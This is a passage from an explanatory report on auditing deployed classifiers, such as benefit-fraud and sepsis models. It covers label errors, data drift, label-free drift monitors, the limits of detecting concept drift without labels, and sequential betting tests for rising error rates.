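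Sampling takes much less work than a full review. In an earlier study, Larson and other colleagues checked 1,000 training documents from each category, 16,000 in all. They estimated that 8.1% of labels were wrong and that a further 1.7% of documents had several valid labels, for a total of 9.8%. The full review of the training pages later found a total of 10.45%, so the sample came within a percentage point while covering 4% of the collection. The gap was slightly larger than chance would explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who read a whole category notice patterns that a sample hides, and they accept that their growing familiarity with the documents may also have contributed.

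An auditor can also compare the labels with the predictions of a model that never trained on them and so cannot have learned their errors. The models of this kind that Larson and Leach tried matched only 44% to 72% of the original labels. Each model therefore disagreed with the labels on at least 28% of pages, but only about 12% of labels were wrong or ambiguous, so most of the disagreements would be the model's own mistakes.

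Larson and Leach present the failure of confident learning as a hypothesis that is well supported by one dataset, RVL-CDIP. They expect the method to work on occasional labelling mistakes and to fail where nobody defined the categories. Fraud labels that come from staff referrals seem closer to the second case, because officers in the same office may tend to be suspicious of the same things. Checking a random sample of claims would take more work than it did for scanned pages, because benefit staff usually record outcomes only for flagged claims, and reviewers would have to investigate the others from scratch.

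## Drift and how much of it shows without labels

A classifier trained on perfect labels can still lose accuracy in use, because the cases or their correct labels change. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the wait for correct labels at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer loans. Until those labels arrive, an auditor can only compare the classifier's inputs and outputs in one period with those in another.

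### Three kinds of drift

Let X stand for a case's input and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of the two, and it can be factored in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

P(X) is the mix of inputs, and P(Y | X) is the probability of each label for a given input. P(Y) is the frequency of each label, such as the base rate of fraud, and P(X | Y) is the mix of inputs among cases with a given label.

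Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, gives the example of a model that detects COVID-19 from the sound of a cough. Its developers collect recordings in quiet hospital rooms, but members of the public later record themselves on phones, with background noise and sometimes starting mid-cough.

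Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose the kinds of fraudulent claim stay the same, but fraud rises from 0.1% to 1% of all claims. The fraud classifier from the earlier example still catches 90% of the fraud and wrongly flags 1% of honest claims, because fraudulent and honest claims each look as they did before. But it flags 1.89% of all claims instead of 1.09%, and its precision rises from 8% to 48%.

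Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the correct label for the same input changes. Mougan Navarro gives the example of a city-centre flat that lost value during the pandemic although the flat itself had not changed. A classifier that sorts flats by whether they are worth more than a given sum would then misclassify some of them.

These definitions overlap. Label shift also changes P(Y | X), since a suspicious-looking claim is more likely to be fraudulent when fraud is more common. It normally changes P(X) too, because more claims have the features typical of fraud. The hardest case for an auditor is pure concept drift, in which P(Y | X) changes but P(X) does not.

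### Large harmless changes and small harmful ones

The size of a change in the inputs is a poor guide to the harm it does. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of claims from people under 40 and on 1% of claims from everyone else. If the share of claimants under 40 goes from 20% to 80%, the inputs change a lot, but the error rate is still 1%. Now suppose the classifier errs on half of the claims from people who work through a new delivery app, and these claims grow from nothing to 3% of the total. The error rate more than doubles, to 0.97 × 1% + 0.03 × 50%, or about 2.5%.

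An alarming change in a classifier's output can be just as hard to interpret. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, the University of Michigan paused the alerts because nurses said there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, compared the alerts three weeks before and three weeks after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The number of alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634.

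Wong and colleagues point out that hospitals had cancelled planned operations and that the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations alone cannot explain the rise, because even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have been only 14%. The other 410 alerts a day could have been correct warnings about sicker patients, false alarms about patients with COVID-19, or a mixture. The researchers did not measure the model's accuracy, so their figures cannot show which. They add that even accurate alerts might not have suited the situation, because hospitals had designed many of their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

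The pandemic did not affect every sepsis model this way. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) tested models for sepsis and two other conditions on past records from two German hospitals, and found no surge in alerts during the pandemic. At one hospital, sepsis alerts had started rising before the pandemic, and went from 11.9% of cases in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, while about 1.7% of patients had sepsis in both years. Even if the model had caught every patient with sepsis, only about 14% of its alerts would have been right in 2018 and 10% in 2021. The area under the curve, which does not depend on the alert threshold, fell only from 96.3% to 95.6%, so an auditor who tracked that figure alone would have missed the increase in false alarms.

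Researchers who have the outcomes can measure the harm from drift. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* took a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 and tested it on patients from 2017–2019. For every 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis than it had in the earlier period, and wrongly flagged seven more of the 89 without it.

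### Comparing two periods

Without outcomes, auditors fall back on two-sample tests, which measure how surprising the difference between two sets of cases would be if both came from the same distribution. Auditors can apply these tests to the input features, the model's scores or the share of cases that the classifier puts in each category.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare a single numerical feature, such as income, between two periods. For every possible value, it compares the share of cases at or below that value in each period. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of earlier claimants and 55% of later ones earn £15,000 or less, and the gap is smaller at every other income, the statistic is 0.15.

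Banks often use the population stability index (PSI), which sorts cases into bands and adds up a term for each band:

PSI = Σ (later share − earlier share) × ln(later share / earlier share)

Here is an invented example with three bands of fraud score.

| Score | Earlier share | Later share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Medium | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| High | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
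| All | 100% | 100% | 0.062 |

A common rule of thumb treats a PSI above 0.2 as drift. The change here does not meet that threshold, even though the share of high scores has doubled and caseworkers would have twice as many claims to review.

When there are many cases, significance tests can detect differences too small to matter. With 100 cases in each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic has to exceed about 0.19 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 cases it has to exceed 0.06, and with a million only 0.002, so almost any real change in a large benefits system will be significant. Solozobov cites a team that monitored supply-chain models in live use and found that every Kolmogorov–Smirnov test was highly significant, but none of the differences mattered in practice.

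Testing features one at a time can also miss changes in how they combine. For example, half of all claimants might be young and half self-employed in both periods, while the self-employed go from mostly old in the earlier period to mostly young in the later one. Separate tests of age and employment would show no change. One remedy is to train a second classifier to predict which period a case comes from, then test it on equal numbers of cases from each period that were not used in training. If it is right clearly more than half the time, the two periods differ in some way.

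It is hard to predict which changes a drift test will detect. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* monitored hospital data through several changes in laboratory practice. The monitor detected no shift when two hospitals replaced their troponin test, which detects heart damage, with a more sensitive version. It did detect shifts at another hospital when there was a change in how often two other blood tests were done.

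The output mix is the easiest of the three to obtain and the most ambiguous. In the fraud example, flags rose from 1.09% to 1.89%. A tenfold increase in fraud would produce that rise, and so would an increase in the false positive rate from 1% to 1.8% with no extra fraud. The number of flags would be the same in both cases, as it was for the sepsis alerts, but about 48% of them would be right in the first case and 5% in the second.

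### The classifier confidence auditor

Ackerman, Raz and colleagues (2021), in *Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers*, tried to track performance more closely by testing the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to the label it chooses. Their program, which they called an "auditor", first records the classifier's confidence on a baseline set where the classifier is known to work well. It then records confidence on each new window of cases, compares the two distributions with a standard two-sample test, and issues a warning if they differ significantly. It needs neither labels nor inputs for the new cases, so an outside auditor could use it with access to a system's logs but not to the personal data behind them.

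To test the program, the researchers left one category out when training classifiers, then mixed cases from that category into the later data. A classifier trained without the digit 3 must mislabel every 3, so the researchers knew that each inserted case would be an error. They looked for the smallest share of inserted cases that the program could detect in at least half of 50 or more simulations.

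| Data | Classifier | Smallest share detected, average | Range across left-out categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Neural network | 1.1% | 1% to 2% |
| Handwritten digits | Logistic regression | 4.0% | 2% to 7% |
| Loans, sorted by grade | Random forest | 1.6% | 1% to 3% |
| Small photographs | Neural network | 8.4% | 6% to 14%, and cars never |

The program worked best on accurate classifiers. The neural network for digits was 99% accurate, the logistic regression for digits 92%, and the neural network for photographs 75%. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a less accurate classifier's confidence is noisier even without drift, and that this noise hides a change.

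A more basic problem is that a network trained without cars did not become noticeably less confident when cars arrived, however many there were. Ackerman and colleagues observed that classifiers often assigned wrong labels with high confidence to items from a category left out of training, perhaps because they have a default category for anything unfamiliar. Confidence is a useful warning sign only if it falls as errors increase.

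They also tried to detect drift from the mix of outputs alone, using standard methods for finding outliers. These methods raised alarms even when the researchers had inserted no drift, and they judged the approach useless. The confidence program didn't raise these false alarms, but in most of the experiments the researchers inserted cases that the classifier was bound to get wrong, so the results give little idea of how often the program would raise an alarm over a harmless change.

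### Predicting the classifier's errors

Later methods are designed to detect only harmful shift. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) trains a second model to predict the size of the classifier's error on each case. This can be easier than predicting the right answer. If the classifier does badly on self-employed claimants, the second model only has to recognise self-employed claimants to predict those errors.

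The second model, or error estimator, learns from labelled cases that the classifier did not train on. Its predictions are usually rough, so the method uses them only to separate large errors from small ones. The developers use a further batch of labelled cases to set two cut-offs. An error counts as large if the true error is above the first cut-off, and the monitor marks a case if its estimated error is above the second. An automated search tries many pairs of cut-offs, discards every pair for which more than 20% of the marked cases have small errors, and keeps the pair that finds the most large errors.

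Once the classifier is in use, the monitor tracks the share of cases it marks. Suppose it marked 10% of cases in the labelled batch, made up of 8% that had large errors and 2% that did not. It now marks 16%. If wrongly marked cases still make up no more than 2% of all cases, at least 14% of the new cases have large errors. The monitor subtracts a margin for sampling error, say 2 points, which leaves 12%. It also adds a margin to the old 8%, say 1 point, which gives 9%. Since 12% is more than 9% plus the developers' chosen tolerance (here zero), the monitor raises the alarm. The margin for the new cases is wide enough to stay valid at every moment of continuous monitoring, a requirement that the next section explains.

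A stricter version compares the 12% with all the large errors in the labelled batch, including any the monitor failed to mark. If these missed errors added 4 points, the bar would be 8 + 4 + 1 = 13%, and the monitor would raise no alarm. Amoukou and colleagues found that this version raised fewer false alarms but missed many more harmful shifts, so they used the looser one in their main experiments. However, the looser version can raise an alarm when large errors have become easier to recognise but not more common.

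The researchers created thousands of artificial shifts in four datasets by hiding part of the data during training and bringing it back gradually. They checked each alarm by running the same test on the true errors. The method detected 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A simpler monitor that averaged the estimated errors detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error estimators were weak, explaining 10% to 26% of the variation in the true errors.

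A test on US census data was closer to real use. For each state, the researchers trained a classifier on 2014 data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to the other states over five years. Only 1.9% of the alarms were false, but the method caught 48% of the harmful shifts. Some of the misses may not have mattered much, because any increase in error counted as harmful, however small. Even so, an alarm from this monitor is much stronger evidence of a harmful shift than the lack of an alarm is that no such shift has happened.

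Its guarantee against false alarms depends on an assumption made in the example, that the share of wrongly marked cases stayed at or below 2 points. Amoukou and colleagues found in their experiments that this assumption held only about half the time. When it failed, the share was often less than one percentage point too high, and a provider could allow for that by setting a slightly higher tolerance. But nobody can measure the excess in a system without labels.

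### Disagreement between plausible models

Another family of methods looks for cases on which models that fit the training data equally well would give different predictions. Such models tend to give the same predictions on cases that resemble the training data. When their predictions differ on a new case, the training data did not determine the answer, and the classifier may well be wrong.

Detectron, a method of this kind from 2022, trains new models to match the classifier on its training data and contradict it on the new cases. This makes it sensitive but prone to false alarms. Amoukou and colleagues compared it with their own method on health survey data. With the full set of 8,593 new cases, Detectron found 98% of the harmful shifts and their method 74%, but 60% of Detectron's alarms were false, against 4% of theirs. They explain that if a perfect classifier's inputs move into a region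 where it is still always right, Detectron can raise a false alarm because it can find another model that fits the old data but contradicts the classifier in the new region.

*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a three-stage disagreement monitor designed to resist such false alarms.

The developers train a neural network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs for each case. The average of this range is the network's prediction. Each random sample from the range acts as a slightly different model.

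To calibrate, the monitor takes a random batch of unlabeled cases from the original period. It draws many alternative sets of predictions for the batch, measures how often each differs from the official predictions, and records the highest rate of disagreement. Repeating this with many batches shows how high the maximum usually goes when nothing has changed.

In use, D3M does the same with a batch of new cases. Suppose each batch has 50 cases, and in 90% of the calibration batches the highest disagreement was at most 8 cases. If the highest disagreement in a new batch is 13 cases, D3M raises an alarm. With this setting, an unchanged batch has a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm.

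Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three datasets in which the classifier was known to do worse on the new cases. The new heart disease records and tissue slides came from different hospitals than the training data. The new photographs came from a new version of CIFAR-10 whose makers had tried to match the original as closely as possible. The table gives the share of 50-case batches in which each method detected the change.

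| Method | Heart disease | Photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test on the classifier's outputs | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Second classifier that guesses the period | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Detectron | 82% | 83% | 96% |
| D3M | 69% | 74% | 99% |

The photographs are a real example of a small but harmful change. Both methods that only look for a difference between the periods did about as well as chance, while both disagreement methods usually found the problem. D3M did not beat Detectron overall, but it has the practical advantage of not needing the training data once the classifier is in use, which matters when those data are medical records. However, its detection rate on the heart disease records varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points, and the average rate fell to 38% with batches of only 10 cases.

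Nguyen and colleagues also tested a harmless change in hospital records. They trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and applied it to each later half-year. The model's performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few alarms, while several of the other methods raised more. The researchers then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on data with growing numbers of patients from other age groups. Performance fell clearly, and every method detected the change.

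The mathematical guarantees for D3M apply to an idealised version and assume that the correct label for each input has not changed. They also don't cover every harmful change, because D3M compares only the highest disagreement between the classifier and any plausible alternative in the old period with the highest in the new one. Suppose one alternative differs from the classifier on 12% of old cases and 3% of new ones, while another differs on 2% of old cases and 10% of new ones. The second alternative's rise is a sign of trouble, but the maximum has fallen from 12% to 10%, so D3M raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in this situation the monitor detects the harm hardly more often than it raises false alarms, however many cases there are. A more accurate classifier makes the situation less likely, because it leaves less room for alternatives that fit the old data.

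An outside auditor would also find it hard to add D3M to an existing classifier, because the provider has to build the special last layer in from the start. The confidence program and the error estimator work with existing classifiers, although the error estimator needs a set of labelled cases.

### Why pure concept drift is invisible

All of these methods have a limit that better engineering cannot remove. The argument, which Solozobov sets out briefly, has three premises.

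1. A monitor without labels computes its result from the inputs alone. Scores, confidence, the output mix, estimated errors and rates of disagreement all come from running fixed models on the inputs, sometimes with random numbers added. Each is a statistic of X, which we can write T(X).
2. How likely T(X) is to take any given value depends only on the distribution of the inputs, P(X).
3. In pure concept drift, P(X) is the same before and after the change.

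So T(X) has the same distribution before and after the change. An alarm based on T(X) is equally likely before and after, so a monitor with a 5% false alarm rate will flag pure concept drift only 5% of the time. Adding more cases does not raise this rate, nor does a larger rise in errors.

For example, a classifier checks 1,000 benefit claims for overpayment and flags everyone whose bank account shows irregular deposits. In world A, the present rules apply. In world B, the government has changed which kinds of income count, so most irregular deposits no longer matter and some regular ones now do.

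| | Claims | Flagged | Overpaid in world A | Overpaid in world B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular deposits | 100 | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| Regular deposits | 900 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 90 |

In world A the classifier wrongly flags 20 claims and misses 10, an error rate of 3%. In world B it wrongly flags 80 and misses 70, an error rate of 15%. The inputs, scores and flags are identical in both worlds, so an auditor without labels could not tell them apart, even knowing that 90 claims were overpaid.

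Solozobov ran a test of this kind on 1.37 million real loans from Lending Club. A simple model was trained on loans made in 2008 and then scored loans from the next ten years. Four measures compared each year with 2008: the PSI of the scores, the PSI of the input features, the uncertainty of the predictions and the distribution of confidence. Solozobov then switched the recorded outcome, default or no default, for a growing share of the loans, from 3% in 2009 to 25% from 2013 onwards, and left the inputs unchanged. In every year, all four measures were exactly the same as they had been without the switch.

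The zeros were inevitable because none of the measures uses the outcomes, and Solozobov presents them more as a check on the software than as a discovery. Another part of the test is closer to what an auditor would see, because real concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs. Solozobov added random noise to three features, once with the outcomes unchanged and once with up to 20% of them switched. The measures responded to the noise, but their readings were identical in both versions. An alarm may therefore go off during concept drift, but the change in the inputs triggers it, and its strength does not indicate how many of the right answers have changed.

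The test also showed that alarms can become uninformative over a long period, because once they are all on, they cannot signal that matters have become worse. Lending Club's borrowers and lending standards changed so much that all four measures exceeded their alarm thresholds every year from 2012 onwards, even without any alteration by Solozobov. This was a deliberately hard case, since few providers would keep a model from 2008 in use for a decade.

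Getting around the argument usually requires rejecting its first premise by bringing in some information about the right answers, such as complaints, successful appeals or caseworkers' corrections. Solozobov also suggests monitoring disagreement between several models, which might reveal concept drift. That can work if at least one of the models has learned from recent labels. If all of them were trained before the change, their disagreement depends only on X, so it would be the same in world A and world B. A later section describes how opponents can exploit this blind spot by deliberately keeping their inputs looking normal.

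### Assumptions that make label-free estimates possible

Mougan Navarro concludes that accurately estimating a loss of performance without labels requires assumptions about the drift. With the right assumption, the calculation can be simple.

If the drift is pure covariate shift, the error rate for each type of case stays the same and only the mix changes. Suppose the classifier errs on 2% of claims from employees and 10% of claims from the self-employed. When the self-employed make up 10% of claimants, the overall error rate is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10% = 2.8%. When they make up 40%, it is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 10% = 5.2%. The auditor can work this out without new labels. The method fails for types of case absent from the old labelled data, such as the workers with the new delivery app, because they have no old error rate.

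If the drift is pure label shift, the share of fraud caught (d) and the false positive rate (f) stay the same, and the auditor can recover the new base rate b from the share of claims flagged, r:

r = bd + (1 − b)f, so b = (r − f) / (d − f).

In the fraud example, r has risen to 1.89%, so b = (0.0189 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01) = 1%, and an auditor would conclude that fraud had increased tenfold. That conclusion would be wrong if the false positive rate had risen to 1.8% instead, because the formula would still give 1%.

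A third approach estimates the error rate from the model's confidence scores. It requires the model to be calibrated, so that, for example, predictions with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time. The expected error rate is then the average of one minus the confidence. For three cases with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, that is (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3 = 20%. Solozobov cites research in which such estimates came close to the true performance but became inaccurate under severe drift. Calibration can also change while a model still ranks cases about as well as before, as happened with the sepsis and delirium models at one hospital in the German hospital study.

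All three calculations would give an error rate of 3% in both worlds, which is correct in world A, but the true rate in world B is 15%. The auditor could not tell from the inputs that the assumptions had failed.

A few labels would reveal the change from world A to world B. Suppose the auditor draws 50 of the claims at random, has experts decide each one under the current rules, and treats four or more classifier errors as a warning. This gives a warning about 95% of the time in world B and about 6% of the time in world A. A monitor without labels and with the same false alarm rate would detect the change only 6% of the time, even with millions of claims.

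## Testing repeatedly for a rise in errors

In the last example, reviewing 50 random claims was usually enough to reveal the change of rules. To catch such a change soon after it happens, an auditor has to keep reviewing, which means getting labels for the right cases and testing repeatedly without raising false alarms by chance.

### Late and selective labels

Prati and de Faria (2026) point out in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* that some labels arrive late and others never arrive. A lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it can count the bad loans it made but not the good customers it turned away.

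Late labels distort the most recent figures. Suppose customers report half of all missed card fraud within two weeks and the rest over the next three months, and the bank treats every payment as legitimate until somebody reports it. The bank then still counts half of the fraud that the classifier missed two weeks ago as correct decisions, so the latest miss rate is too low. The auditor can avoid this by scoring each month's decisions three months later, but then learns of any change three months late.

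Prati and de Faria propose an interim estimate that counts an unlabeled payment with a 10% probability of fraud as one-tenth of a fraud and nine-tenths of a legitimate payment. In their experiments, this recovered the share of positives caught in some real settings but only partly corrected precision. The estimate relies on the classifier's probabilities, and concept drift can make them wrong without any visible sign.

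Selective labels are harder to repair because waiting does not help. According to *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), researchers who use AI to label records commonly check only the flagged cases. The remedy, as in the search for wrong labels, is to also check a random sample of the unflagged cases.

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims, and reviewers find fraud in 600 of the flagged claims. Precision is 60%, but the miss rate is still unknown. The reviewers then check a random 500 of the 9,000 unflagged claims and find 10 frauds, or 2%. At that rate, the classifier missed about 180 frauds in all, so its miss rate is about 180 out of 780, or 23%. The 95% interval for the miss rate is roughly 10% to 33%.

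Missed fraud tends to have scores just below the threshold, so the auditor can review more claims in that range. Every unflagged claim still needs some chance of selection, and the calculation has to allow for the unequal chances. Here the auditor splits the same 500 reviews unevenly.

| Unflagged claims | Total | Reviewed | Frauds found | Claims each review stands for | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
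| Just below the threshold | 1,000 | 300 | 42 | 3.3 | 140 |
| Lower scores | 8,000 | 200 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| All | 9,000 | 500 | 43 | – | 180 |

An auditor who ignored the unequal chances of review would divide 43 by 500, get 8.6%, and estimate 774 misses instead of 180. Reviewing more cases chosen the same way would not remove this error. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) gives a general version of the problem, in which outcomes and scores both run from 0 to 1 and rise together. The true average outcome is 0.5, but someone who checks every case scoring above 0.5 and very few others will get an average close to 0.75.

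When misses are rare, even a proper sample may contain too few of them. *Who Is the Regression About?* describes a pilot of 400 records that turned up four misses, too few to draw a conclusion with its procedure. A sample may also contain no positive cases. If 0.1% of claims are fraudulent, a random sample of 1,000 claims contains no fraud more than a third of the time, and the miss rate is then zero divided by zero. Some software reports this as 0% or 100%, which looks like a sudden change on a chart. Prati and de Faria instead report no value.

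### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose the auditor now has a random sample of labels every week and tests whether the error rate has risen above 5%. The test has a significance level of 5%, so a classifier whose error rate is exactly 5% has a 5% chance of triggering a false alarm each week. If the samples are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. The auditor should expect two or three false alarms during the year.

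An ordinary test's guarantee covers only one look at the data, at a sample size fixed in advance. Many monitoring systems check the data far more often than once a week. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) examined what it calls the industry's usual practice for monitoring an AI model that grades another system's answers, which is to rerun a 5% test on a rolling window whenever a new observation arrives. The test raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. When there was a real change, 16 of 60 alarms went off before the change.

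One fix is to divide the 5% false-alarm risk among the 52 tests, leaving about 0.1% for each. With 100 labels a week, the auditor would then need 14 errors to raise an alarm instead of 10. If the true error rate doubled from 5% to 10%, the chance of an alarm in a given week would fall from 55% to 12%, and the average wait would be about eight weeks, or 800 labels. The corrected test is slow because it considers each week's labels separately. Thirteen errors a week for a month would not trigger it, although together they would be strong evidence that the error rate had risen.

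Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, raises a different objection, that a large enough sample makes even a trivial change statistically significant, such as a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.99%. Tests on inputs have the same problem. The auditor therefore needs to set a limit on the error rate before testing and raise an alarm only when the rate exceeds it. Drift that pushes the error rate over this limit is harmful, and an alarm raised while the rate is within the limit is false.

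### A test built as a bet

A sequential test keeps its false-alarm guarantee however often someone looks at the data. An auditor can build one by betting against the claim that the classifier's error rate is at most 5%. The auditor starts with an imaginary stake of 1. After reviewers label each randomly chosen case, the auditor multiplies the stake by 1.95 if the classifier was wrong and by 0.95 if it was right, and raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

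Five errors among the first 11 cases would be enough, because the stake would then be 1.95⁵ × 0.95⁶, or about 20.7. If there were only five errors in the first 100 cases, the stake would be about 0.2.

The two multipliers come from a general formula that Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use:

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ(z − ε))

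Here z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision, ε is the tolerated error rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. With ε = 0.05 and λ = 1, the multiplier is 1.95 for an error and 0.95 for a correct decision.

If the true error rate is p, the average multiplier is 1.95p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.95 + p. At an error rate of 5% this equals 1, so the bet is fair. At any lower rate the auditor loses money on average.

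This limits false alarms. In a fair or losing game, no rule for when to stop can raise the average final stake above 1. Suppose the auditor stops as soon as the stake reaches 20, and let q be the probability that it ever does. Since the stake can't go below zero, the average final stake is at least 20q. So 20q ≤ 1, and q ≤ 5%. Jean Ville published this result, now called Ville's inequality, in 1939. The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the classifier's whole life. It holds even if the error rate varies or the cases are dependent, as long as the chance of an error on the next case, given everything seen so far, is never above 5%.

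Now suppose the error rate has risen to 10%. Because the stake grows by multiplication, its logarithm grows by addition. The average growth per label is

0.10 × ln(1.95) + 0.90 × ln(0.95) ≈ 0.0668 − 0.0462 = 0.0206.

The logarithm of the stake must rise from 0 to ln(20), which is about 3.00, so the alarm comes after about 3.00 / 0.0206 ≈ 145 labels on average. The true average is a little under 160, because the last error usually takes the stake past 20. Both figures are far below the 800 labels of the corrected weekly test. However, individual runs vary widely, and an auditor who reviews only ten cases a week would still wait more than three months on average.

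The size of the bet determines which increases the auditor will catch. The next table leaves out the small correction for overshooting 20.

| True error rate | Labels needed, λ = 1 (multipliers 1.95 and 0.95) | Labels needed, λ = 0.4 (multipliers 1.38 and 0.98) |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | May never raise the alarm | 800 |
| 10% | 145 | 215 |
| 20% | 32 | 62 |

With the larger bet, the stake tends to shrink whenever the error rate is below about 7.1%, even though the limit is 5%. A classifier that errs on 6% of cases has only about a one-in-five chance of ever triggering the alarm. If the alarm does not trigger, an auditor therefore cannot conclude that the error rate is within the limit.

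Wrong labels can also push the measured error rate over the limit, so the auditor has to allow for them when setting the limit. Prati and de Faria add that a change in the base rate can move the overall error rate even if the classifier treats fraudulent and honest claims the same way as before. The fraud classifier from the first section misclassifies 1.0% of claims when 0.1% of them are fraudulent, and 1.9% when 10% are. The auditor can avoid this confusion by betting separately on the miss rate and the false positive rate. To keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5%, the auditor would raise the alarm for each bet at 40 instead of 20.

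### Comparing present errors with past ones

Sometimes an audit tests whether the classifier has become worse since its release, rather than whether its error rate exceeds a fixed limit. The error rate at release is then also an estimate. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) therefore compare confidence bounds on the two error rates.

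Before release, the auditor tests the classifier on a fixed set of labelled cases and calculates an upper bound on its error rate. In one simulation with 1,000 cases, the upper bound was around 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. If the classifier erred on 5% of the cases, the upper bound would be about 7.5%. Adding a tolerance of 5 points would put the alarm threshold at about 12.5%.

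After release, the auditor recalculates a lower bound on the current error rate each time new labels arrive. Suppose the classifier now errs on 16% of cases. After 300 labels, the lower bound might be 6 points below that, at 10%, which is too low to trigger the alarm. After 1,500 labels, it might be only 3 points below, at 13%, which would trigger the alarm.

The lower bound has to hold at every moment, which the auditor can achieve by running a separate bet against each possible error rate, such as "at most 5%" or "at most 6%". When the stake in a bet reaches its limit, the auditor rules out that rate, and the lower bound is the lowest rate not yet ruled out. If the upper and lower bounds each have a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, because a false alarm requires at least one of them to be wrong. Amoukou and colleagues' label-free monitor, described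 in the previous section, adapts this procedure.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested their method on a network that reads handwritten digits, using damaged copies of the images and a tolerance of 10 points. Only one kind of damage, which shifted and distorted the digit's position, consistently set off the alarm, though it arguably looks the mildest to a human. In a second experiment they added fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog was consistently harmful.

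### Error rates that keep moving

When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas's test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began. This average can hide a recent rise in errors. If a classifier errs on 5% of its first 900 cases and 15% of later cases, the average takes another 900 cases to reach 10%.

Timans and colleagues test a stricter claim, that the chance of an error is within the limit at every step. They assume nothing about how the data change, so the shift may be sudden or gradual and may affect the inputs, the labels or both.

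With a bet of fixed size, a long period of good performance can make the test very slow to detect a later rise in errors. Suppose the limit is 5%, and the classifier errs on only 2% of its first 1,000 cases. With λ = 1, the stake falls to around 10⁻¹⁶. If the error rate then jumps to 10%, the auditor will need about 1,900 more labels to bring the stake back up to 20.

The auditor can adjust the size of each bet according to the recent error rate. While that rate is below the limit, the auditor bets nothing and so loses nothing. When it rises above the limit, the auditor bets more, especially if the recent results are consistent. The false-alarm guarantee still holds because the auditor fixes each bet before seeing the next label. Using fewer recent results makes the bets react faster but also makes them more sensitive to noise.

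In one experiment, a system had to recognise images from outside the collection its classifier was trained on. The researchers raised the share of these images by 5 percentage points every 200 steps and repeated the experiment 50 times, allowing a 10% chance of a false alarm. The average error rate followed the true rate closely, but monitoring it alone produced too many false alarms. The betting methods stayed within the 10% limit but raised their alarms later.

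Another experiment used real changes in land use. A model trained on 11 years of satellite images classified images from the next five years. Its error rate, the share of images whose correct label was missing from the model's list of candidates, dipped in the second of those five years and then rose sharply. The adaptive bet had the shortest detection delays of the methods that controlled false alarms.

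Timans and colleagues monitored many thresholds at once, each with its own stake. The guarantee applies to each threshold separately, so a provider who picks the threshold that currently looks best needs a further correction before claiming the guarantee for it.

### False alarms against delay

Statisticians use two numbers to describe a monitor that runs indefinitely. The average time to false alarm is how long the monitor runs, on average, before it raises an alarm when the error rate has stayed within tolerance. The detection delay is the time between a harmful shift and the alarm.

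A monitor can also avoid the problem of old losses by starting a new bet with every label and raising the alarm when any bet reaches its limit. But the extra bets create more chances for a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result by the statistician Gary Lorden, which guarantees that the average number of labels before a false alarm is at least as large as the limit. With a limit of 20, the guaranteed average is only 20 labels, which is too few to be useful in practice, so the auditor has to set the limit much higher.

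| Alarm limit | Guaranteed average time to false alarm | Approximate delay after a rise to 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 labels | 145 labels |
| 500 | 500 labels | 300 labels |
| 5,000 | 5,000 labels | 415 labels |
| 50,000 | 50,000 labels | 525 labels |

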